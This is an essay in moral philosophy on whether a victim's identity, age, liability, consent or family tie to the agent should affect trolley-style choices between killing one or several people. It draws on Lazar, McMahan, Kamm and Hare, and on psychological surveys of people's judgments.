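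Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Alice or Bob is the winner, and afterwards you can either give each of them 100 units of well-being or give the winner 169 and the loser 36. Before the toss, the unequal division gives each an expected (169 + 36)/2 = 102.5, so both would want you to plan on it, and the ex-ante prioritarian agrees. After the toss, nothing is uncertain, and the equal division scores √100 + √100 = 20 while the unequal one scores √169 + √36 = 19, so the ex-ante prioritarian now favours the equal division.

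If holding the toss makes Alice and Bob each one unit worse off, a naive ex-ante prioritarian will still hold it, because he prefers an expected value of 101.5 for each of them to a certain 100. He will then change his mind and leave each of them with 99. The same pattern occurs in Case One, but this case involves no killing and no constraint.

He could avoid this by keeping to his original plan, but Gustafsson regards that as a significant departure from consequentialism. What he ought to do after the toss would then depend on what Alice and Bob could have expected before it, not just on the consequences of his remaining options.

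## Should it matter who the people are?

Kowalczyk's A, B and C differ only in where they are. In a real emergency, one of them might be the agent's daughter, or ninety years old, or the person who cut the trolley's brakes.

Bare identity is the mere fact that a person is A and not B, apart from facts about them such as their age, past and family. Suppose A and B swapped places, ages, pasts and families, so that the only difference left was which of them was which. Consequentialists, contractualists and rights theorists would each give the same verdict as before the swap, because consequentialists rank outcomes by how people fare, Scanlon's principles mention nobody by name, and everyone has the same right not to be killed. Even Taurek, who rejects the anonymity proof's assumption that A's survival and B's are equally good, would agree that the swap doesn't change what a stranger may do.

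This test is easy to pass. Even a theory that permitted killing redheads would pass it, as long as A would lose his protection if he became a redhead. The theories differ on which facts count, and some of those facts can reverse the usual preference for one death over two.

### Years left to live

Suppose you can rescue either a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or some 75-year-olds who would each live another 10, and every year of life is equally good.

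| Choice | Count lives | Add up the years | Compare the largest single losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 20-year-old or two 75-year-olds | Save the two | Save the one (60 against 20) | Save the one (60 against 10) |
| One 20-year-old or ten 75-year-olds | Save the ten | Save the ten (60 against 100) | Save the one (60 against 10) |

A consequentialist who cares about well-being will usually add up the years lost, while a contractualist will compare the losses one person at a time. They agree about the case with two 75-year-olds but disagree about the case with ten, unless the contractualist thinks that losing ten years is serious enough for several such losses to be added together. Scanlon's tie-breaker doesn't help the older people in either case, because none of their claims is equal to the young woman's.

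The number of years lost may be the wrong measure of how much death harms someone. In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan discounts the harm of death for a being that has little or no desire for its own future good, and he applies this to most animals. If the same holds for newborn babies, a newborn may be harmed less by death than the 20-year-old, despite losing more years.

A rights theorist can accept that death harms the young more and still deny that age affects whom we may kill. Burri, in a thesis on permissible harm, argues that death is bad for us because it deprives us of good life, and also that each of us should have primary say over what others may do to us. The 20-year-old would lose more good life by dying, but the 75-year-old has the same authority over his life as she has over hers, so nobody may push him in front of a trolley to save her. This view is less helpful to the tram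 driver, who must kill either the young woman or the two older people, because Foot's instruction to do the least injury doesn't settle whether two short futures are worth more than one long one.

### Attackers and volunteers

Two men are about to murder someone, and you can stop them only by killing both. A consequentialist who counts only deaths must say you should let the murder happen. He can reply that murderers tend to kill again and resistance deters others, but we can suppose that these two would never hurt anyone else and nobody will hear of the case. Most people would still think you may kill them.

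Rights theorists explain this by saying that the attackers are *liable*, meaning that they have lost their right against this use of force. McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* separates such cases from killing for the greater good, because the person killed has done something that lowers the moral barriers to harming him. Contractualists can reach the same verdict by arguing that each attacker has only a weak objection to a principle that permits defence, since he could have kept himself safe by not attacking, and that a second attacker doesn't make this objection stronger.

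McMahan (2018) holds that people do not lose their right not to be killed merely by being dangerous. Suppose a gust of wind has blown two people off a cliff, and they will crush a man below unless he destroys them as they fall. They are not responsible for the threat they pose, so on McMahan's view they keep that right, just as innocent bystanders do. If he is right, the man may not kill even one of them to save himself.

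Responsibility also comes in degrees, and it is hard to say how much makes someone liable to attack. Lazar raises this problem for war in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*. If paying taxes and voting are enough, then nearly every adult in a modern state is liable. If liability requires much more, many soldiers on the unjust side aren't liable either, and a justified war will involve killing people who have kept their rights.

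Consent can also favour two deaths over one. Suppose a child needs a heart and a pair of lungs, and one of her grandparents offers the surgeon the heart and the other the lungs. Thomson's visitor refused to waive his right, but the grandparents have waived theirs, so a rights theorist has no complaint on their behalf if their decision is sane and free. A consequentialist cares about consent only for its effects. He will forbid the operation if he counts lives but probably require it if he counts years, even if the grandparents refuse. A contractualist has to consider everyone who would live under a principle allowing such gifts, including old people whose families might start to expect them to donate.

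### The child and the strangers

In 1793, William Godwin imagined a fire in the palace of Fénelon, an archbishop and writer, in which a rescuer can save only Fénelon or his chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, because his books would benefit thousands of people, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother. He asked what magic in the word "my" could change the answer.

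Only two people are in danger in Godwin's fire, but he decides between them by counting people elsewhere. If we replace Fénelon with two ordinary strangers, the same reasoning requires the rescuer to leave his mother behind. Kagan's *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* describes consequentialism as never allowing agents to favour their own interests at the expense of the greater good. A consequentialist can soften the verdict by adding that the world goes better when people love their families, and that we should be glad the son has the disposition that would lead him to save his mother, but saving her would still be wrong.

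Bernard Williams thought this whole approach to the case was mistaken. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) recounts his example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. Williams suggested in 1981 that if the man stops to ask what morality requires, he has "one thought too many", since he should save her simply because she is his wife. Troy Jollimore goes further, holding that the thought of her should drive everything else from his mind. Raja Halwani distinguishes between the man acting on the thought that his wife is drowning and letting that thought silence all others, which Halwani finds terrible.

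Halwani's worry becomes more serious when there are more strangers, or when the man can reach his wife only by running his boat over two swimmers. If he thinks only of her, he won't notice the swimmers. Lazar also thinks the objection is misplaced once other people have claims. A father would be behaving badly if he weighed what he might lose before helping his son. But if he puts his son ahead of people he owes something to, he can't justify that to them just by saying "he's my son", and has to explain why the relationship matters.

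A contractualist can offer the strangers such a justification. Nearly everyone has someone they would want to save first, and a principle that forbade this would be a heavy burden on anyone who had to live by it. The two strangers die under the more permissive principle, but they may have children of their own, whom it would have allowed them to save first. The argument is weaker for strangers with no family, who are put at risk by the permission and never use it.

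Scheffler's prerogative also permits the rescue. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, points out that this permission covers whatever the agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being, so it isn't really about self-interest. Suppose it lets a mother give her child's life three times the weight of a stranger's. She may then save the child and let two strangers die. But a hybrid view like Scheffler's original one contains no constraint on killing, so she may also kill two strangers to save the child. Anyone who accepts the first permission and rejects the second needs a reason to treat them differently.

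### Killing to save one's own child

Lazar argues, contrary to what most people would say, that a mother may sometimes kill a stranger to save her daughter, as long as she kills only one person and doesn't use the stranger as a means. In his example, a woman can divert falling meteors with a missile.

1. A meteor will kill five strangers unless she diverts it onto one. She should divert it.
2. One meteor is heading for five strangers and another for her daughter, and she has one missile. The diverted meteor will land in an empty field. She should save her daughter.
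3. A meteor is heading for her daughter, and she can only divert it onto a stranger. Since her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons to save the five, and those outweigh her reasons not to kill the one, she should divert it.

He illustrates the reasoning with numerical weights, which he says are arbitrary. Each weight has one part for the victim's interests and another for what the woman herself would be doing.

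| What she might do | Weight of her reasons against it |
| --- | --- |
| Kill one stranger | 100 + 900 = 1,000 |
| Let five strangers die | 5 × (100 + 110) = 1,050 |
| Let her daughter die | 200 + 900 = 1,100 |

With these weights, letting two strangers die counts for 420 and killing two counts for 2,000. The mother should therefore save her daughter rather than two strangers, but she must not kill two strangers to save her. That is what most people would say, and the model shows that the two verdicts are consistent. (It would also forbid her to turn a meteor from two strangers onto one, so the argument's first step really does need something like five.)

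But the argument also applies to killing more than one stranger. Lazar accepts that if a mother may kill one person to save five, she may kill two to save ten. Suppose she should also save her daughter rather than ten strangers, as many parents surely believe. By the same steps, her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons not to kill two people. To avoid this conclusion, Lazar would have to say that a mother's duty to her child outweighs five lives but not ten, and it isn't obvious why the line should fall there.

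He might say instead that she is only *permitted* to choose her daughter over the ten. Permissions don't combine in the same way. In an example adapted from Kamm, you may miss an appointment to rescue a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may play golf rather than take that risk, but you may not play golf instead of keeping the appointment. Lazar answers that the risk, not the golf, excuses you from the rescue, whereas the daughter's life is at stake in both of the mother's choices.

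But Lazar then describes a harder case about saving oneself. You may save your own life rather than ten strangers' lives, and saving ten strangers can justify diverting meteors onto two people. Yet he finds it implausible that you may divert a meteor onto two people to save yourself. How much a duty can demand of you differs from how much it weighs against your other duties. This is why he prefers the version on which the mother *must* save her daughter. In support, he borrows an example in which two meteors are heading for the only copies of two book manuscripts, yours and a stranger's. Saving the stranger's manuscript would be generous, but letting your own son die to save a stranger's son would not be, because your son's life was not simply yours to give up.

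In his reply, *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, McMahan doubts that weights taken from one pair of options carry over to another, since killing may raise considerations that don't arise when every option is a rescue. His main objection is that the argument covers only threats that already exist. If the mother could stop the meteor only by setting off a bomb that would kill a bystander, McMahan thinks she may not do it, just as Foot's doctors may not release the gas. He also thinks a permission like this is plausible, if at all, only for the closest relationships, and wouldn't extend to killing a bystander to save a neighbour. But he allows that a parent might be permitted to save her child in a way that kills a bystander, even when the child may not save himself that way.

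*Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* suggests another way to separate saving from killing. It argues that some relationships give us reasons only in particular contexts or with respect to particular goods. Being someone's mother might then be a reason to rescue him first but not a reason to kill for him. This view would match most people's answer about the two strangers, but it would also forbid her to divert the meteor onto one. Its defenders would have to explain why even parenthood should stop mattering there.

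None of this quite settles what a tram driver should do if his daughter is alone on the side track and two strangers are on the main line. He will kill somebody whichever track he takes. Under a rule of minimizing his killings, he would have to kill his daughter, even though she has the same right not to be killed by him as each stranger has, and also a claim on him as her father.

### Someone who will die in any case

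Suppose that Ann will die within the hour whatever anyone does, and that killing her now would save Ben. The choice is then between Ann's death alone and the deaths of both. Consequentialists will say that you should kill her. Contractualists can easily compare the losses without adding them up across people, because Ben would lose decades and Ann at most an hour. The only remaining objection to killing her would be a ban on killing.

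Rights theorists are divided. Ann hasn't waived her right not to be killed, and her last hour belongs to her. But McMahan, who denies that killing a bystander to save one other person can be the lesser evil, thinks there may be an exception for a bystander who would unavoidably die soon anyway. It is unclear what counts as "soon". A theory that permits killing someone with an hour left needs a verdict on someone with a day or a month left. Contractualists and consequentialists can let the case for killing weaken gradually as the remaining time grows, but if a right either forbids the killing or doesn't, there has to be a cutoff.

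In other cases the victim would die only because of what the agent would otherwise do. Suppose you may turn a trolley away from five people and onto a man, killing him, but may not throw him in front of it, even though that would only paralyse him. If you can do either, it seems you should throw him. Kamm calls this *secondary permissibility*. An act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible when it replaces a permissible act that would have been worse for the same person.

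The principle also applies when the options kill different numbers of people. Suppose you may turn the trolley onto Ann and Ben, who would both die as a side effect, but you could instead stop it by pushing Ann in front of it. Pushing Ann is secondarily permissible, since she would have died anyway and Ben will live. By contrast, Kamm's driver may turn his trolley toward two people but perhaps not drop a third man in front of it. So you may kill one person instead of two if that person is among the two, but perhaps not if he is someone else, a difference that consequentialists consider irrelevant.

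The principle fits the complaints each person could make. Ann loses nothing by the push that she wouldn't have lost anyway, whereas the third man loses his life. But this depends on what would actually have happened otherwise. If you could never have brought yourself to turn the trolley, and would have let the five die, then Ann would have lived if you hadn't pushed her. You can't justify the push to her by saying that you would have been *allowed* to kill her another way. If the principle covers only people who would have turned the trolley, Ann has less protection against someone more willing to kill. And if you could push either Ann or Ben, each would rather you pushed the other, so you can't tell either of them that they lose nothing by being pushed, and you might have to toss a coin to choose between them.

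### From Jack to Jill

Most of these disputes assume that weighing one person's costs against another's benefits differs from weighing costs against benefits within a single life. In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare (2009) challenges that assumption with sequences of possible situations in which one person changes smoothly into another.

Chappell gives a version of the argument in *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011). It assumes only that your preferences are transitive and that you are minimally decent, meaning you prefer one situation to another if some people are better off in it and nobody is worse off.

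1. Begin with a situation that contains a boy called Jack.
2. Imagine another in which he is very slightly different and very slightly better off. He is still Jack, so a decent person prefers the second situation.
3. Keep going. After enough small changes, the situation contains a girl called Jill, who is better off than Jack was.
4. You preferred every situation to the one before it, so by transitivity you should prefer the last to the first.

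If this works, you should prefer one situation to another whenever you can pair up the people in them so that some are better off than their partners and none are worse off, even if the partners are different people. Suppose Alan, Bob and Christine need the same medicine. Imagine that Alan, who survives, gradually becomes Bob, while Bob, who dies, gradually becomes Alan. At each step Christine lives a few days longer, until she survives too. Nobody is worse off than at the step before. The sequence starts with Alan's rescue and ends with the rescue of Bob and Christine, so Taurek should prefer to save the two. His objection to the anonymity proof doesn't obviously help him here, because no single step replaces one man with the other.

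Chappell objects that at some step the person we cared about is gone. If you love Jack, you can reasonably prefer the last situation that still contains him to the next one, which contains somebody slightly better off. *Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011), also by Chappell, discusses Hare's answer, which is that who exists in an imagined situation depends on which situation is actual. Suppose a child called Janus is halfway between Jack and Jill. If Jack's situation is actual, Janus is Jack, somewhat altered, but Jill is someone else. If Janus's situation is actual, Jill can be Janus, somewhat altered. Neighbours in the sequence are always the same person, so Jack doesn't disappear at any particular step.

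That answer shows only that you should favour each situation over the one before it when those are your two options. But a rescuer chooses between Alan's life and the lives of Bob and Christine, and can't bring about any of the situations in between. As Chappell notes in *Option Dependent Preferences* (2011), Hare therefore needs a further principle of rationality, roughly that options you can't take shouldn't affect your choice among those you can. Someone who refuses to count lives can reject this principle, since on Otsuka's account they already let the verdict on saving Alan depend on which other options are open.

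A rights theorist can accept the whole argument about rescue without accepting that it justifies killing. The morphing sequence gives you a reason to prefer that Bob and Christine live, but if Alan is a healthy visitor and they need his organs, saving them requires killing him. Gradually changing who he is doesn't change the fact that you would be killing someone. A review of Hare's later book *The Limits of Kindness* lists killing one to save several among the conflicts that minimal decency alone can't settle.

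### What people say they would do

Psychologists have tested how far people's answers depend on who the victim is. In *Evolution and the Trolley Problem* (2010), Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues asked 652 people at a farmers' market in the United States whether they would flip a switch to save five strangers from a trolley if doing so would kill one person on another track. Each participant read one of 32 versions, which varied that person's sex, age and kinship to the participant.

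| The one person on the other track | Share who would flip the switch |
| --- | --- |
| A stranger | 77.4% |
| A cousin, great-aunt or great-uncle | 51.8% |
| A half-sibling, grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew | 47.4% |
| A parent, child, brother or sister | 34.3% |

Averaged over strangers and relatives, 34 percent of people would kill a two-year-old, 56 percent a 20-year-old, 59 percent a 45-year-old and 62 percent a 70-year-old. They treated the 20-year-old much like the 70-year-old, so they were protecting small children more than they were weighing how many years each person had left. In a second study, of 956 students, between 73 and 80 percent would sacrifice someone who wasn't their partner. Only 25 percent of those in a relationship would sacrifice their partner, and 50 percent of single students would sacrifice an imagined one.

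Bleske-Rechek and colleagues explain these answers by evolution, which would have favoured people who saved their relatives and mates. Even if they are right, the preference may be more than a bias, since participants may have thought they owed something to their families. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) reason that if people recognize such obligations, they should think better of someone who must choose between helping a relative and a stranger if he helps the relative. The farmers' market study can't show whether participants felt obliged, because they said what they *would* do, not what they may or should do, and a father who says he couldn't flip the switch might still believe that he ought to.

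The largest survey, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), concerned a choice like the tram driver's. Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions, from people in more than 200 countries and territories, about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. People strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. They also tended to spare people of high social status, although status is not in itself a reason to spare someone under any of the three theories. The participants were volunteers who had found a website, so the figures are a rough measure even of what humanity thinks.

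In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) studied how race affects these judgments. They first asked 238 students which features of a victim should affect whether it is right to harm him for a greater good. Thirteen percent said race, 54 percent said social distance and 62 percent said age. A different group of 88 students then read about someone who throws a man in front of a trolley to save 100 musicians. For half the students, the man was Tyrone Payton and the musicians were the New York Philharmonic, while for the others, the man was Chip Ellsworth III and the musicians were the Harlem Jazz Orchestra.

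When the victim was Chip, liberal students were more willing to endorse the sacrifice and the principle that it is sometimes necessary to let innocent people die for a greater good. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared among 176 students and members of the public who read about throwing a mortally injured man out of a sinking lifeboat. Of the members of the public, 92 percent said that the man's race made no difference to their answers. In a study of 144 students about military attacks, conservatives were more tolerant of civilian deaths when the civilians were Iraqi rather than American. The samples are modest and several of the results only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

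What these findings show depends on which fact about the person changes the verdict. If someone says that race is irrelevant but changes his verdict when the victim's name suggests a different race, he has made a mistake by his own standard, and at least one of his verdicts is poor evidence about killing. Someone who spares his sister and sacrifices a stranger has not made that mistake, because he may well think that the relationship matters. A survey can't show whether he is right, even if everyone agrees with him.

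The victims' identities also matter to philosophers who argue from cases. Kamm compares trolley cases, which are designed so that rival theories imply different verdicts, to scientific experiments. The victims in such cases should be as anonymous as possible, since a name or nationality can apparently change the result.

Asking people to be consistent doesn't remove the influence of a name. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the footbridge story, one after the other. Their answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.98, and all of them said that race should play no part. But liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to sacrifice either man than liberals who read about Chip first.
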